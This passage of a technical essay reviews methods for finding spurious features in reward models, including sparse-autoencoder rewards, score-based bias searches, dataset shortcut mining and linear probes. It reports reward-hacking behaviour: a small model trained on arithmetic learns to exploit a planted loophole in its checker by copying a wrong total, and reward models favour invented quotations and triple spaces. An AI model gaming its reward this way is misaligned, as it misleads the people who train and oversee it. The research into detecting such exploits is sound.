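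Reusing the features on another reward model is risky too. Features chosen on the Skywork model raised the Hard accuracy of AllenAI's Tulu reward model from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. This reversed the Tulu model's bias and reduced its overall accuracy by 6.5 points.

### Rewards made of sparse features

A developer can also build the reward from sparse features at the start, so that nobody has to name a feature before training. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. It cuts a Llama-3 model off at its middle layer, passes the last token's activation through a sparse autoencoder, and computes

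r = Σ w_i z_i

where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is a weight learned from preference pairs. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. The arrangement doesn't seem to cost accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench2, and a conventional Skywork reward model scored 71.8.

This sum shows how much each feature contributed to a reward, but it is harder to know what a feature represents. GPT-4o named the features after reading texts that activated them, and it associated feature 60427, which has a positive weight, with ethical considerations. Yet one of the three texts printed as examples is an invitation to ask further questions, like those chatbots put at the end of an answer. If the feature responds mainly to friendly closing lines, SARM is rewarding a stock phrase, and the label wrongly suggests that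 it is rewarding attention to ethics.

Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most closely associated with preferred answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards of preferred safety answers in RewardBench2 rose, while other rewards hardly changed. This shows that the feature is active mostly on those answers, but a feature for apologies would produce the same result. *UNMASK* found that 89% of answers containing words such as "sorry" in the safety part of RewardBench2 were preferred.

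Planting a preference would test the labels properly. A developer could train SARM on data in which a fixed phrase marks the better answer, then check whether any feature with a large positive weight gets a label that mentions the phrase. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs much less training. The researchers leave the language model unchanged and count how often each sparse feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers. They keep the 128 features most associated with preferred answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. Projecting an answer's activation onto these 256 directions gives 256 numbers, which a small network turns into a score. Each projection is a linear probe whose direction comes from the dictionary. The method was trained on about 1,000 labelled examples and has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared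 with 39 to 108 million for the reward models tested alongside it. It was the most accurate of the five reward models on questions about truthfulness.

SparseRM selects features using only the preference labels, so it can't distinguish features that track quality from features that merely correlate with it. A length feature that is active on 70% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones qualifies as easily as a truth feature with the same rates. The result is a short list of candidates for a researcher to examine, some of which may be spurious.

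### Searching with only the scores

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for unnamed biases without access to the activations. They run a separate search on each of 20 topics, such as requests for Python debugging or questions about events that never happened. Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. The researchers then give another language model several answers to the same prompt with their scores, and ask it to propose attributes that could explain why some scored higher. They don't mention reward models in the instructions, to make it less likely to list known biases.

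For each proposed attribute A, a language model then rewrites answers to add A while changing as little else as possible. R(A) is the average rise in reward, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with A. The attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward (R(A) > 0) but the judge prefers it in fewer than half of the pairs (J(A) < 0.5). The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them, and repeats this for five rounds. A final test of the remaining attributes uses rewriting models from three companies, in case one of the models habitually changes something else as well.

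Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, one of the five models that Fein and colleagues probed. It produced 17 candidates on 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed the final test. The search found the preference for extra spaces through a typo in one sampled answer. The typo led the language model to propose spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40. A variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces between words. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 in the training batch, although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. The preference appeared on most but not all conversational topics.

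Another candidate was a short quotation attributed to an official, in answers about made-up events. This prompted the researchers to test a broader attribute, invented details that aren't obviously wrong. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a 93% chance that a judge would prefer the answer with the invented details, but the actual judge preferred it in 16% of pairs.

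To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences by raising the score of any answer that opened with a word like "Certainly", contained section headings, or contained a list. They also added random noise. They tested only whether the first step of the search would propose the planted attribute. It did so most often when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, and much less often when nearly all or nearly none did. Each estimate comes from only ten trials.

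The language model also proposed the affirmative opening when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues infer that its proposals aren't limited to attributes that separate high scores from low ones. They may be guesses based on general knowledge, since all three attributes are well-known habits of chatbots. If so, recall would be higher here than for a preference nobody has written about.

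A feature that never appears in the sampled answers can enter the search only as a variation on something else, as the spaces did. The search would almost certainly miss a trigger word like SUDO. Probing is better suited to rare features, because a researcher who suspects one can write examples of it. The search is also more expensive than probing, and the cost of the judge's answers limited Wang and colleagues to one family of reward models. They also tried looking for undesirable sparse features that raise the reward, but found that less fruitful.

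The search works well with the probe because it produces a named attribute and a set of answers rewritten to have it, which provide the matched pairs needed to compute a difference of means.

### Searching the preference data

*UNMASK* looks for shortcuts in the data instead of in a model. A language model reads unlabelled examples and writes candidate features as short programs, such as one that returns true if an answer has more than 300 words. Statistical tests then keep the features that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

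In the Focus part of RewardBench2, 82% of the answers over 300 words were rejected ones. The reported odds ratio of 6.39 implies that about 42% of shorter answers were rejected. Having more than three bullet points was almost as strong a sign of rejection. In the part that tests factual accuracy, however, section headings marked the preferred answers. A developer who penalised formatting everywhere would therefore improve the reward model's accuracy on Focus but reduce it on the factual part.

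These results describe a benchmark, and *UNMASK* didn't test any reward model for these features. Its other experiments show that a model may not use every shortcut in a dataset. It found ten shortcuts in a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had documented there. It then removed each feature from real examples to see whether two trained classifiers changed their predictions. BERT relied on nine of the ten features, and a related model, RoBERTa, relied on six. Neither appeared to use the feature most strongly associated with a label, although that test had only 27 examples.

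The run cost $9.54 in language model calls, mostly for rewriting the examples. It is a cheap way to name features to probe, but each feature still needs to be tested on the reward model itself.

Once shortcuts have been identified, erasing a linear direction isn't necessarily the best way to remove them. When *UNMASK* used LEACE to erase the confirmed features from BERT, accuracy on ordinary test data fell by about 15 points. Retraining BERT alongside a simple model that absorbs the shortcuts lowered it by at most 1.2 points. On a test set designed to defeat those shortcuts, retraining raised accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 4.9 for LEACE.

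### When reading the answer is enough

A probe can work perfectly on some features and still be pointless. In a 2026 experiment, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to do arithmetic, with a program checking its answers. The experimenter planted a loophole in the program so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it accepted 55 as well as −5. There was no reward model, so the probe read the model being trained.

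At first the model never came across the loophole. The experimenter then printed the wrong total in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, included an example that copied it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied that total every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

A linear probe on the average activation of the generated tokens distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. A probe would have been more useful before the model wrote anything, when there was no output to check, but at the last token of the prompt its AUC was only 0.565.

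The experimenter also tried to produce an exploit that would be harder to spot, by making the program require at least four lines of working without checking them. The experimenter hoped the model would write plausible steps and then give the copied number. Instead, the model learned to do the sums properly and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, so there was no disguised exploit on which to test the probe. The experiment used one small model and one run of each version, so it is weak evidence about how often such exploits arise in larger systems.

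Probes are redundant for many spurious features in reward models. For example, a one-line program can find triple spaces and delete the extra ones before the text reaches the reward model, which removes the problem without changing the model's activations. For any feature this easy to detect, a developer can test whether the reward depends on it by adding it to some answers and scoring them again.

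### Features that no text rule captures

Word counts and text patterns can't detect invented details, such as a made-up quotation. Hedging that goes beyond stock phrases is also hard to detect this way, as is the style of a particular language model. *UNMASK* acknowledges that its short programs can't express shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. None of its 95 candidates passed the statistical tests on the part of RewardBench2 that covers precise instructions. This result doesn't show whether that part contains no shortcuts or only shortcuts that the programs can't describe.

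A language model acting as judge can detect many such features, but it has to process every answer, and reinforcement learning can produce millions. A probe needs the judge only for the few hundred or few thousand answers used to fit and test it. After that, it takes one dot product per answer, on an activation the reward model has already computed. This is probably the clearest practical case for a probe in a reward model, provided the probe beats a text-only classifier and remains accurate on new subjects and wordings.

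Probes can also show whether a model encodes information that its output doesn't reveal. The models trained to repeat Bob's mistakes kept a linear signal for the correct answer while giving the wrong one. Skywork-V2-8B might similarly encode that a quotation is invented and reward it anyway, or it might not encode this at all. Its scores would look the same in both cases. If a probe trained on real and invented details succeeded on new topics, the developer could try to make the reward use that information, for example by retraining the head. If careful probing at several layers and tokens found nothing, the model would more likely need new training data or a way to look facts up.
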